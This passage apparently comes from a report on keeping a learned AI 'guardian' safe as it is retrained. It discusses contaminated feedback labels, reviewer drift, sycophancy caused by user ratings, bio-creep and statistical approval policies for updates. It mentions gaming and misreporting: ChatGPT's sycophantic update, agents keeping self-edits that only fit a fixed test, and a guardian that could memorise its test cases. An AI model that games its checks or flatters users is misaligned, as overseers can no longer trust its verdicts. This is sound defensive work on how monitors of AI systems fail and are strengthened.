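The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors followed the model only some of the time. The doctors' own error rate mattered much less than the model's. Adam and colleagues also tried simulating doctors who trusted the model less as its measured error rate rose. This worked for one type of model but not for another, whose rising threshold lowered its error rate on the original data. The simulated doctors therefore trusted that model more, although its predictions on new patients were no safer.

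Models that learned only from the newest records deteriorated fastest, while models retrained on all the data, including the original clean labels, deteriorated more slowly. In one comparison, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained every year on contaminated records, but both did worse than a model retrained on clean records.

Two years later, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, asked how much partial correction helps. They compared two models that initially put about the same number of wrong labels into the records. One had a false positive rate of 20%, but a random half of its errors were kept out of the records. The other had a stricter threshold and a false positive rate of 10%, and all its errors entered the records. The model with random corrections deteriorated considerably less. Random corrections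 remove some of the errors a model makes with confidence, whereas a stricter threshold removes only those near the borderline.

The firm therefore has a reason to review confident approvals as well as doubtful ones. But the simulation corrects errors at random, while real reviewers probably catch obvious mistakes and miss plausible ones, so correcting half the errors may help less in practice than in the simulation. A later correction also cannot recall a file that has already been sent, whereas a stricter threshold can stop it from going out.

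These simulations assume that wrong predictions turn into wrong records in a simple way, so they cannot predict how fast a guardian would drift. Adam and colleagues do cite a real case. Malik's 2020 analysis of price estimates on the property website Zillow found that the estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly by inflating prices after overestimates.

### Signs of contaminated labels

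Contaminated labels make a guardian look better than it is. If the firm's reviewers had copied every verdict in the first month, the log would contain 278 violations, all caught. There were actually 200, and the guardian missed 20.

To test for this, Adam and colleagues proposed that the hospital compare the share of recorded deaths the model predicts before doctors start using it with the share it predicts afterward. A sudden rise suggests that the model's predictions have begun to influence the records. The firm could likewise check whether reviewers agree with the guardian more often once they can see its verdicts. Greater agreement could also mean that the guardian has improved, so the firm would need independent labels to tell the difference.

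The most effective remedy in the 2020 simulations was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death, whether or not the prediction was right. The resulting model did nearly as well as one trained with exactly the corrupted labels removed. The researchers caution that this depends on the data, since discarding these cases improved the model even without any feedback.

The firm could do the equivalent by discarding every approval that nobody had examined independently. But approvals make up 97% of its log. Without them, the new data would be mostly rejections and could push the guardian towards refusing nearly everything. The firm would have to keep its original labelled cases in every round of training, as Adam and colleagues did.

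Reviewers can also contaminate the log by acting on a correct warning. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines risk scores that prompt people to intervene. The interventions change the outcomes, so a replacement score trained on those outcomes can misjudge the risks. Suppose the firm's guardian flags a spreadsheet, a reviewer deletes the clients' names before sending it, and nobody complains. If the log attaches this harmless outcome to the original spreadsheet, the next guardian learns that files with clients' names are safe to send. To prevent this, the log has to store the edited file as a separate case.

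### Reviewers whose standards move

Careful reviewers can add to the drift too. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues observed nine practitioners who graded a language model's outputs with a tool that turned their grades into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed those criteria, which the researchers called criteria drift. Practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of faults, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. The study shows that criteria drift happens, but nine participants are too few to show how often.

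Criteria drift can be useful. A reviewer may notice that the firm's consent rule does not cover clients who have died, and the firm can then decide what the rule should mean. The danger is that reviewers settle such questions without telling anyone. After seeing the guardian approve a hundred files that contained publicly listed addresses, a reviewer might start treating such addresses as exempt, although the original constraint covers all personal data. The reviewer would then add wrong labels despite examining every file, so a check for deference would not detect the problem.

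The firm could test for this by mixing last year's cases into this year's queue. If reviewers approve cases they once refused, and nobody has changed the rule or the consents, their standard has moved.

### What repeated selection does to a model

Theorists have studied a related loop in generative models, which produce text or pictures. People choose the outputs they prefer, developers train the next model on those choices, and the cycle repeats.

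Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, modelled this with a simple rule. In each round, a person sees *K* outputs and picks one. Every output *x* has an attractiveness *s*(*x*), and the chance of picking it is its share of the total attractiveness on display. If the next model learns only from the chosen outputs, and learns perfectly, then

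new share of *x* = old share of *x* × E[*K* *s*(*x*) / (*s*(*x*) + *s*(*y*₁) + … + *s*(*y*ₖ₋₁))]

where the *y*s are the other outputs on display and E is the average over what they might be. An output that is more attractive than its usual competitors gains share, and one that is less attractive loses it.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average attractiveness rises in every round by at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times its variance, divided by its highest possible value. The rise can stop only when the variance is zero, so the model ends up producing only the most attractive outputs the first model could produce. This happens even if people's preferences stay the same, because a mild preference compounds from round to round.

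Suppose the firm's guardian drafts two explanations for each verdict, reviewers pick the better one, and the firm retrains the guardian on their picks. At first, 10% of the drafts mistakenly treat publicly listed addresses as exempt. Reviewers find these drafts convincing and choose them two times out of three when the other draft does not make the mistake. Under the formula, each round of training only on the picks changes the share of drafts with the mistake from *p* to *p*(4/3 − *p*/3). The table shows this share if the firm trains only on the picks, and if a tenth or half of each round's training data comes from the original drafts instead.

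| Rounds | Picks only | One-tenth original drafts | Half original drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 10 | 73% | 48% | 14% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 14% |

If the original drafts make up a constant tenth of each round's data, the share with the mistake eventually settles at about 71%. Keeping these drafts in the data cannot eliminate the mistake because they contain it too. If people corrected them first, the mistake would die out whenever the corrected drafts made up more than a quarter of each round's data.

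### How much fixed data is enough?

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that a model stays within a fixed distance of its reference data if that data makes up a large enough share of each round's training data. The share must be more than half when people choose between two outputs, and more than three-quarters when they choose among four, as users of some image generators do. Smaller shares can also work, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

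Reviewers disagree with one another and contradict themselves. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for both. It proves that when the share of fixed data is above the same threshold, the model approaches a single outcome wherever it starts, and small changes in people's preferences have only small effects. Without fixed data, a small change in preferences can lead to a very different outcome.

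Selection can also distort a model in ways nobody chose. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues selected generated pictures by how confidently a classifier recognised them. The classifier was more confident about some subjects than others, and the mix of subjects became increasingly uneven, even though the selection rule favoured no particular subject. When most of the training data was real pictures, the mix stayed roughly even. If a firm retrained its guardian only on the guardian's most confident verdicts, difficult kinds of request might similarly disappear from the training data.

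### When preferences and the model change together

The theorems above treat people's preferences as fixed, apart from random variation. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when the model also changes those preferences. In their simulations, users' preferences move a little towards the model's average output after every round, much as criteria drift would move a reviewer's standard towards the guardian's verdicts.

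If the model trains only on the users' choices, any output can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences. The model then produces only that output, and the users come to prefer it. In an experiment with ten kinds of picture, when users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% of the model's output was aeroplanes after 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When 90% of the training data was a fixed, even mix of real pictures, the model's output stayed close to even whichever of the two users initially preferred.

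Wei and colleagues proved that enough fixed data leads to a single outcome from every starting point. At the settings they used in the experiment, however, the proof applies only if people's choices make up less than one part in ten billion of the training data. The researchers note that their formula assumes the worst case. The experiment is therefore the better evidence that 90% fixed data can be enough, but it covers only a few starting points.

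The choice of fixed data can matter as much as the quantity. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four kinds of picture to keep at least an 8% share of the output. An even mix of fixed data failed for all four, even though it made up half of the training data. A mix that favoured the four kinds succeeded for all of them while making up only a third of the training data. It cost about 7% more, because they treated these kinds as expensive to collect. The firm could likewise raise the share of forbidden requests in the fixed cases well above the natural 2%.

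### When two groups select

People other than reviewers often help choose what a guardian learns. Engineers, for example, may first decide which corrections enter the training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a similar arrangement, in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public then selects from what the updated model produces.

If the two groups share some favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only influences which ones. Falahati and colleagues also proved that when the groups' favourites differ, this kind of repeated selection cannot simultaneously preserve what each group alone likes best, give both groups equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point.

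The theorem assumes fixed preferences, perfect training and a dataset in which the original data eventually becomes negligible, so it does not rule out designs that keep a fixed share of original data. But it suggests that a firm should decide what a constraint means before any department's labels reach the guardian, rather than leave disagreements to retraining. If the legal and sales departments interpret consent differently, the result of retraining may depend on who filters the labels first.

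The assistant may also be learning. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train partly on each other's outputs. For a single model, more human selection brings the outputs closer to people's preferences. With two models, it can push outputs further from those preferences, because a change in one model alters the other's training data, and the other's outputs then affect the first. Improving the guardian's labels might therefore not be enough to prevent drift if the guardian and the assistant keep learning from each other.

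### What carries over to a guardian

The main worry in these papers is that generative models will lose variety. A guardian doesn't need varied verdicts on the same request, and if reviewers always preferred the correct verdict, repeated selection would train it very well.

The theory applies to a guardian to the extent that its labels depend on what reviewers like. A reviewer who looks up a client's contract is checking a fact, but one who picks the more convincing of two explanations is expressing a preference, as is an employee who gives a verdict a thumbs-up. Retraining on these preferences makes the guardian better at pleasing people, which helps only if the verdicts they like are correct.

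### How user ratings helped make ChatGPT sycophantic

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, a score used in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably strengthened the effect, but the company published no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the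 other changes.

The sign-off also failed to stop the update. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such problems as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

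A guardian's users have an even stronger reason to reward agreement, because they want their requests approved. If employees gave every refusal by the firm's guardian a thumbs-down, 180 of the 278 bad ratings would be for correct refusals. The 20 employees whose requests it wrongly approved would probably give a thumbs-up. A guardian trained on these ratings would learn to approve more requests like the ones it correctly refused and the ones it wrongly approved.

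### Reviews that work better

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the guardian's verdict until the reviewer has decided. Hospitals do something similar in what Adam and colleagues call a silent trial, in which a model's predictions about real patients are hidden from the doctors so that they cannot influence the doctors' decisions. A silent trial cannot show what will happen once the doctors see the predictions, so the firm would need to keep hiding some verdicts for as long as it uses the guardian.

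Hiding the guardian's verdicts from reviewers makes more work for them, because they have to examine each file from the beginning. It also does not work for appeals or for queues that contain only refusals, because reviewers already know that the guardian refused the request. Reviewers therefore need a mixture of approvals and refusals, and the guardian's written reasons have to stay hidden along with its verdicts.

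Samples of approvals can reveal false approvals, but small samples say little about rare errors. In the firm's first month, 20 of 9,722 approvals were false. The chance that 300 randomly chosen approvals include none of them is about

(1 − 20/9,722)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54

At ten minutes a file, this audit would take the firm 50 hours and would be more likely than not to find no false approvals. If an update doubled the number of false approvals to 40, a sample of 300 would still have a 29% chance of containing none. Even if about 1% of approvals were false, or nearly 100 a month, the sample would have a 5% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original 20, reviewers would have to check about 1,450 approvals, which would take around 240 hours.

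Reviewers can find more errors in the same time by concentrating on approvals that seem risky, such as files with many names or verdicts close to the threshold. They still need to check some approvals at random, because a guardian that has drifted may make new mistakes with high confidence. To estimate the total number of errors from such a sample, the firm also has to record how likely each approval was to be chosen for review.

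Planted violations give much more information per case than randomly sampled approvals. Suppose the firm writes 100 forbidden requests, mixes them into the guardian's queue and makes sure that no approved file can leave. A guardian with a false approval rate of 10% would approve about ten of them. Reviewers would have to check about 4,860 ordinary approvals to find as many mistakes. But planted violations cover only the kinds of request that somebody thought to write. Random samples are slower, but they can reveal kinds that nobody expected.

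The firm could test its reviewers in the same way, by showing them 40 cases in which it knows the guardian's verdict is wrong. If they overturn only four, they are probably examining about one in ten cases, and the firm should give their confirmations less weight. This estimate assumes that reviewers find the mistake whenever they examine a case. If the mistakes are hard to see, a low score may instead mean that the reviewers lack information or training.

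People who sign off updates need to see individual cases as well as the totals. In the earlier example, retraining reduced the firm's total errors but raised its false approvals. A reviewer who saw only the totals would probably accept that update, but a list of planted violations that the old guardian refused and the new one approved would give them a specific reason to reject it. To check whether anyone would stop a bad update, the firm could occasionally submit one made by retraining a copy of the guardian on wrong approvals.

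## How should a proposed update be tested before it takes over?

To test an update, a firm first has to decide whether to compare it with the guardian in use now or the one it originally deployed. It also has to allow some margin, because no finite test can prove that two guardians are equally good.

Small losses can add up if each update is compared only with the current guardian. Suppose the document-sharing firm updates its guardian every month and accepts any update whose false approval rate is at most one percentage point above the current guardian's. The rate starts at 10%, or 20 of the 200 forbidden requests a month. If each update raises the rate by the full point, it reaches 22% after a year and the guardian approves 44 forbidden requests a month, although every update passed its test. If the firm had compared each update with the original guardian, the limit would have stayed at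 11%.

Statisticians who study drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Bio-creep requires a steady supply of slightly worse candidates. A guardian that learns from its own approvals could produce them, because its labels can be biased in the same direction every round.

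### Comparing with the last version or the original

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep in medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only algorithms that stayed fixed, but it had just proposed letting manufacturers agree in advance on a procedure for later changes. Feng and colleagues compared several automatic policies for approving such changes.

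They scored the software on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. For a guardian, the equivalents are the share of forbidden requests it rejects and the share of legitimate requests it approves. In the firm, these start at 90% and 99%. An update counted as acceptable if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one improved.

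In the first simulation, each proposal lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the one before, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten rounds of improving. The table shows the average final score over 50 runs, with one number for both sensitivity and specificity because they ended almost equal.

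| Approval policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Approve no updates | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the original version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

In the first simulation, comparing each update with the last version failed because it let through about nine updates that together lost seven points. Comparing each update with the original prevented this. But in the second simulation the original was poor, so comparing updates with it gave little protection once the software had improved. A later version could lose much of the earlier gains and still easily beat the original.

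The five-point margin would be too wide for a guardian. The earlier update that raised the firm's false approvals from 20 to 30 a month would pass, because sensitivity fell by exactly five points and specificity rose. A firm that cares more about leaks than delays needs a much smaller margin for false approvals.

### Testing against every approved version

Feng and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to approve an update only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Comparing it with the original protects against slow decline, and comparing it with the best later version protects the improvements. If the firm's guardian improved from 10% to 8% false approvals, a one-point margin would limit later versions to 9% false approvals.

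Each test can pass a bad update by chance, so the policy also limits the tests' total error probability within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 rounds, or at most one bad approval in every five windows on average. Over 200 rounds, this could still allow an average of nearly three bad approvals. An endless window would give a stronger guarantee, but the allowance would eventually run so low that hardly any update could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

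The remedy also delays good updates. In a simulation where developers retrained the software on a growing dataset, every updating policy ended with sensitivity and specificity of about 0.95 or higher. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 with the remedy, 0.840 with comparison to the last version and 0.922 with automatic approval of everything. A similar delay at the firm would mean more weeks of needless refusals, which is probably worth accepting to avoid leaks.

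The policy failed in one simulation where each version's performance rose and fell over time. It sometimes approved a proposal that was worse on average because the proposal looked better than the version in use at that moment. The final score averaged 0.63, compared with 0.77 for software that never changed. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant before using their policy.

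### When conditions change

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) designed a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several strategies side by side, ranging from approving everything to approving nothing. After each batch of labelled data, it gives more weight to the strategies that have made fewer errors. It can also abstain for a fixed penalty, which in a hospital could mean referring the patient to a human expert. Because it can always abstain, the policy can keep its average loss below that penalty plus a chosen margin.

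None of the four fixed strategies that Feng tested was best in every simulation. Repeated statistical tests worked well in stable conditions but poorly when conditions changed just after each approval. When the learning policy could choose among 12 strategies, it matched or beat the best fixed strategy each time.

Leaving a model unchanged was also risky. On ten years of intensive care records, the average loss of a model that predicted deaths rose from 0.08 to 0.10 without updates, but stayed around 0.08 with the learning policy.

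The approach is attractive because a guardian can abstain by asking a person. But Feng's guarantee assumes that conditions change only a limited amount at a time, that every batch has correct labels, and that a single measure captures the loss. For a guardian, a single measure could hide an increase in leaks. The policy is also a second learning system, and a run of good updates would make it more likely to approve the next one.

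Testing an update on a reference set of requests offers some protection, since the update cannot pass merely because this month's requests happened to suit it. But the set can become outdated as new kinds of request appear, and it can become a less reliable test with repeated use.

### Designing a reference set and reusing it

If the firm built its reference set from 1,000 ordinary requests, only about 20 would be forbidden, and the original guardian would approve about two of them. With so few, even a doubling of the false approval rate would be hard to detect. With 200 forbidden cases, the guardian would approve about 20, which would put its true rate between about 6% and 15%. The firm therefore has to add forbidden cases deliberately, along with enough legitimate ones to reveal false refusals. It should include every important kind of file, and borderline cases that people settled by reading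 the contract. Each label should come with the clause or consent record that justifies it, because reviewers' standards can change.

A reference set can become less reliable even if nobody trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that when people use results from a test set to choose what to try next, their choices begin to fit chance features of that set. Suppose the firm tries 20 updates, each with an actual false approval rate of 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the best-scoring update will approve only about 12 of the 200 forbidden cases by luck. Its rate will appear to be 6%, and the firm may build its next update on it even though it is no better than the other 19.

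Such false improvements are common. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examined a rule that accepts an update whenever its score on validation data rises. Across five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5 to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on separate data. Among accepted updates with gains of half a point or less, 38 to 64% were no better. Sunaryono's alternative chooses an update using two-thirds of the data and tests it on the remaining third, rotating which third is held back. It accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. At most 1.7% of the updates it accepted were false improvements.

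*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language-model agents that revised their own instructions and kept any change that raised their score on a fixed set of 40 questions. When no large improvement was available, 72 to 100% of the changes they kept made them no better on new questions.

ZayxShawn's remedy scores an update using only the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 when the new version is right and by 0.5 when the old one is right. The update passes if the score reaches 20, which takes at least eight questions that only the new version answers correctly. If the new version is no better, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This test reduced false acceptances to almost none in the experiments, but the 5% limit applies to each update separately. Across 20 independent tests of updates that are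 no better, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64%.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, control the error over the whole series while reusing one test set. Whoever proposes the updates learns only whether each one passed. The test set can then influence later proposals only through the sequence of passes and failures, and the number of possible sequences is limited. The method divides a total error allowance, α, among them all. With one candidate per round, the share for round *t* after *p* accepted updates is

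α / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × *C*(*t* − 1, *p*)]

where *C*(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to place *p* acceptances among the earlier rounds. If α is 5%, the first update gets an allowance of 1 in 80. The twelfth, after three acceptances, gets about 1 in 10 million.

A smaller allowance makes real improvements harder to detect. If two versions differ in correctness on 5% of 2,000 test cases, the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect is about 1.6 percentage points in the first round and 2.9 in the twelfth, according to the paper's formula. In experiments lasting 200 rounds, the method still accepted no false improvements, while they made up as much as 20.7% of the updates accepted by competing methods. Its final systems performed almost as well as the best.

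Other methods limit the damage from reusing a test set. Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable test set, but according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses it can withstand grows only with the square of its size. According to *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), developers can reuse a test set without limit if they restrict the range of possible updates before anyone sees the test set.

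### Checking only the changed verdicts

Testing on fresh requests avoids the problem of reusing test cases, but people have to label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and having people label only those where the versions disagree. When the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label wouldn't help show which is better. In the paper's experiments, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. More than half of the harmless updates needed no labels, because the versions disagreed so rarely that the update could not have done much damage.

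The idea suits a guardian especially well. The earlier update would approve 60 of the firm's 278 rejected requests. People could check all 60 in ten hours and learn exactly how many false approvals the update would have added that month.

Balachandran's test allows each update a small loss relative to the current version, and these losses can add up. Balachandran describes the test as ruling out bio-creep, a gradual decline over successive updates, because it shares an error allowance across the whole series. This makes the test unlikely ever to pass an update that exceeds its permitted loss, but it doesn't limit the total of the permitted losses. The firm can prevent the losses from adding up by keeping a copy of the original guardian and checking every request that the original rejects and the new version approves.

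If people label a case because a user complained about it, the guarantee no longer holds, since complaints depend on the outcome. The firm should instead check all the changed verdicts or a random sample. When Balachandran simulated abrupt shifts in the data, a test designed to be wrong at most 5% of the time was wrong 15.9% of the time. Restarting the test regularly reduced this to 6.5%.

### A fixed limit and fresh cases

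A firm can also set a maximum error rate that no version may exceed, regardless of how the current version performs. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) develops a test for enforcing such a limit on AI systems that analyse data. One example is deciding whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product. Wrongly claiming that two products are equivalent resembles a false approval, and the researchers wanted this to happen at most 5% of the time.

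Their method freezes each proposed version and only then simulates new datasets where the right answer is known to be "not equivalent". It uses the number of wrong claims to calculate an upper confidence bound on the version's error rate. The version goes into use only if this bound is below the limit in every simulated scenario. Later updates face stricter tests because the error allowance for update *r* is proportional to 1/*r*², so the allowances never add up to more than a fixed total, however many updates follow. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also gives later updates smaller shares of a total allowance, and it keeps the current version when the evidence is unclear.

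In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs. One policy accepted any update proven to improve the system's detection of equivalent products, and in every run it put versions above the 5% limit into use. A policy that reused a fixed set of simulated studies did so in 20% of runs. The new method never did, and its final versions still had 82% of the detection ability that the best permitted updates could have achieved. In a second example, about features of a shopping app, the fixed set did as well as the fresh cases because it happened to cover the situations where the harmful updates went wrong.

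Sun and colleagues also give an extreme example of what a fixed set can miss, in which a version matches a sound method on every stored case but makes the wrong claim on every new one. A guardian could likewise memorise the right verdicts for the firm's reference set and approve everything else.

### An approval policy for the document-sharing firm

The firm could adapt this method by limiting wrongful approvals to 12% of the requests that the original constraint forbids, or 24 of the 200 a month. For each update, software would generate 2,000 new forbidden requests by copying ordinary ones and adding clients who have not consented. Every request built this way should be rejected, so people would need to check only a sample.

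Suppose the firm accepts a 5% chance of ever putting a guardian above the limit into use. Under the 1/*r*² rule, the first update would get an allowance of about 3% and would pass if it made at most 212 false approvals in the 2,000 cases. A guardian only as good as the original would pass about 82% of the time. By the tenth update, the allowance would be 0.03% and the maximum would be about 190 false approvals. The same guardian would then pass only about a quarter of the time, but one with a false approval rate of 8% would almost always pass.

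An overall limit could hide a serious change in one kind of file. If medical records made up 5% of forbidden requests, a rise in their false approval rate from 10% to 50% would raise the overall rate by only two percentage points. The firm should therefore apply the limit to each important kind separately. With five kinds and 2,000 cases each, a first update no better than the original would pass all five tests only about 38% of the time. Generating 10,000 cases of each kind would largely solve this problem, and would take computing time rather than staff time.

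A guardian that rejected everything would pass all these tests, so the firm also needs a limit on false refusals. It could require each update to refuse no more of a fresh sample of legitimate requests than the current guardian does. Sun and colleagues note that adding a performance condition does not weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the generated cases resembling real violations, but these cases, like planted ones, can miss kinds of violation that nobody expected. The firm should also run last month's requests through both the original guardian and the new one, and have people check every request that only the new one approves. If they find a new kind of false approval, the firm should reject the update and add similar cases to the generator. As a last check, the firm could test the update on its hand-labelled reference set and tell the developers only whether it passed.

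The test must cover the guardian as the firm will use it, including its memory, threshold and written policy. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two statistical tests each had an error rate of about 5%, but a system that tried the second whenever the first failed had a rate of 5.9%. If the assistant may resubmit a rejected request, the test must allow the same number of attempts. If the guardian learns through memory, the firm must also freeze that memory between approved updates, or the guardian in use would soon differ from the one tested.

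Less frequent updates would leave more time for these checks and use up the error allowance more slowly. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) calculates how long a firm should wait between updates when improvements are uncertain. In its model, the best interval is inversely proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the expected improvement relative to its random variation. If that ratio halves, the best interval becomes about four times as long.

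## How can one write down what a guardian may and may not change?

A change specification records which parts of the guardian an update may change and what limits the update must stay within. People have to decide both, and they have to set a limit before a test can show whether an update stays within it.

A written specification states whether and how far each part of the guardian (its weights, memory, threshold and written policy) may change. For example, "no update may let the guardian approve a medical record that the original guardian would reject" sets a limit, which "the guardian may improve with feedback" does not. The specification also states what evidence an update needs, who must agree to it and how to undo it.

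The list has to include anything else that affects the verdicts, such as the consent register and the software that supplies the guardian with context. If a supplier replaces the underlying language model, the verdicts can change even if the firm edits nothing. The test cases belong on the list too, because a guardian that could edit them could pass any test.

To be able to undo an update, the firm has to save and restore all the guardian's parts together, because old weights combined with new memory would make a guardian that nobody has tested. It also has to keep the faulty version's verdicts out of later training, or the next update could bring the same errors back. And someone has to recheck the emails that the faulty version approved and the restored one would reject.

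### Fixed rules outside the learner

A firm can put some rules in ordinary software that runs alongside the guardian and cannot be altered by any update. Suppose the document-sharing firm's mail system looks up every client named in an attachment and blocks the email if any of them has not consented. If this check blocks 150 of the 200 forbidden requests a month, even a guardian that had drifted into approving everything would let only the other 50 through.

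Such a check covers only what somebody can express in code. It would miss a client described as "the owner of the bakery on Mill Street", and perhaps a name in a scanned letter. If the mail system uses a learned model to find names, an update that made the model overlook more of them would let more files out, even though the fixed rule itself had not changed.

### Learning only to refuse

Under one-way learning, the guardian may add refusals on its own, but people must agree to any new approval. The safest way to build this is to keep a frozen copy of the original guardian and release an email only if

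the original guardian approves it **and** no learned refusal applies to it.

Whatever the system learns, it then still rejects any request that the original guardian would reject, unless a person grants an exception. Apart from those exceptions, it can wrongly approve only requests that the original would also have wrongly approved. There could never be more than 20 of these among the firm's first month of requests.

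Training a single model only on refusals would not give the same guarantee, because a change to the weights can alter verdicts on unrelated cases. The guarantee also assumes that the original guardian always returns the same verdict on the same request. It applies to each request, not to the monthly total of false approvals, which would still rise if the assistant learned which forbidden requests the original guardian misses and made more of them.

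Adding refusals also increases the number of false refusals. Suppose each month's new refusals stop 10% of the remaining false approvals and 1% of the legitimate requests that still get through.

| Months of learning | False approvals a month | False refusals a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 98 |
| 6 | 11 | 666 |
| 12 | 6 | 1,200 |
| 24 | 2 | 2,177 |

After two years, the guardian refuses 22% of legitimate requests, and only people can reverse this. If employees appeal 30% of the false refusals, reviewers face 360 such appeals a month by the end of the first year, or 60 hours of work at ten minutes each. If reviewers began to grant appeals without examining them, they would introduce the false approvals that the design was meant to prevent.

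One remedy is to let each learned refusal expire after three months unless a person confirms it. If people confirmed only the correct ones, false refusals would level off at about 390 a month. The guarantee would still hold, because an expired refusal only returns the decision to the original guardian.

Another option is to test each new refusal against cases that should stay approved. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, ran a similar experiment, though on a learned scoring function rather than a guardian of an AI agent. The function covered a three-dimensional space, sampled at 8,000 points. It correctly accepted 783 points near an expert's path but also gave some reward to 4,927 points that it should have rejected. Each patch could only lower the scores around a faulty point, and the software shrank or dropped patches that would have damaged the correct ones. After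 12 rounds, no faulty points remained and all 783 correct points were still accepted. This is encouraging, but the software could identify which of the 8,000 points were faulty, whereas the firm knows the right answer only for requests that someone has examined.

### Letting the guardian propose a change of rule

A guardian could also draft changes to its own rules, including looser ones, without the power to adopt them. For example, if employees keep appealing its refusals to send files to auditors, it might propose an exception for auditors under contract. The old rule would apply until someone with authority accepted the new one.

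Employees' complaints nearly all favour leniency, so the people deciding on a proposed rule need more evidence than the cases that prompted it. The firm could apply the rule to last month's requests and have people examine every verdict that changes.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes a step like this in a broader proposal for systems of several AI agents. The paper uses "constraint drift" to mean that a rule loses its force during a task. For example, one agent's summary might turn "do not delete outside auth" (auth is a folder of code) into "clean up irrelevant files". This can happen without any update to a guardian.

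One proposed remedy is to turn each important rule into a signed record. The record contains an executable test, the rule's scope, its priority, an expiry date and a version number. It also contains a hash of the rule's wording, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Before a critical action, software checks that the agent is using the current rules and has permission for the action, and that the action passes every rule's test. The software records each decision in a log where every entry depends on the one before, so later tampering would show.

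Agents in this design learn only to be more useful within the rules. Training compares the usefulness of runs that kept every rule, while a run that broke one counts as a violation, however good its result. Violations may show that a rule is vague or too strict, and the system can then propose a repair to the rule's test or scope. The repair must pass through governance, so learning cannot loosen a rule to earn a higher reward. The paper doesn't specify who should approve a repair or what evidence they should require.

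Li and colleagues tested part of the design by replaying 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. Sensitive information leaked somewhere in 68.9% of the runs. Filtering only the final output lowered this only to 68.8%, because most leaks also occurred in messages between agents or in shared memory. Checking those channels as well lowered it to 5.7%.

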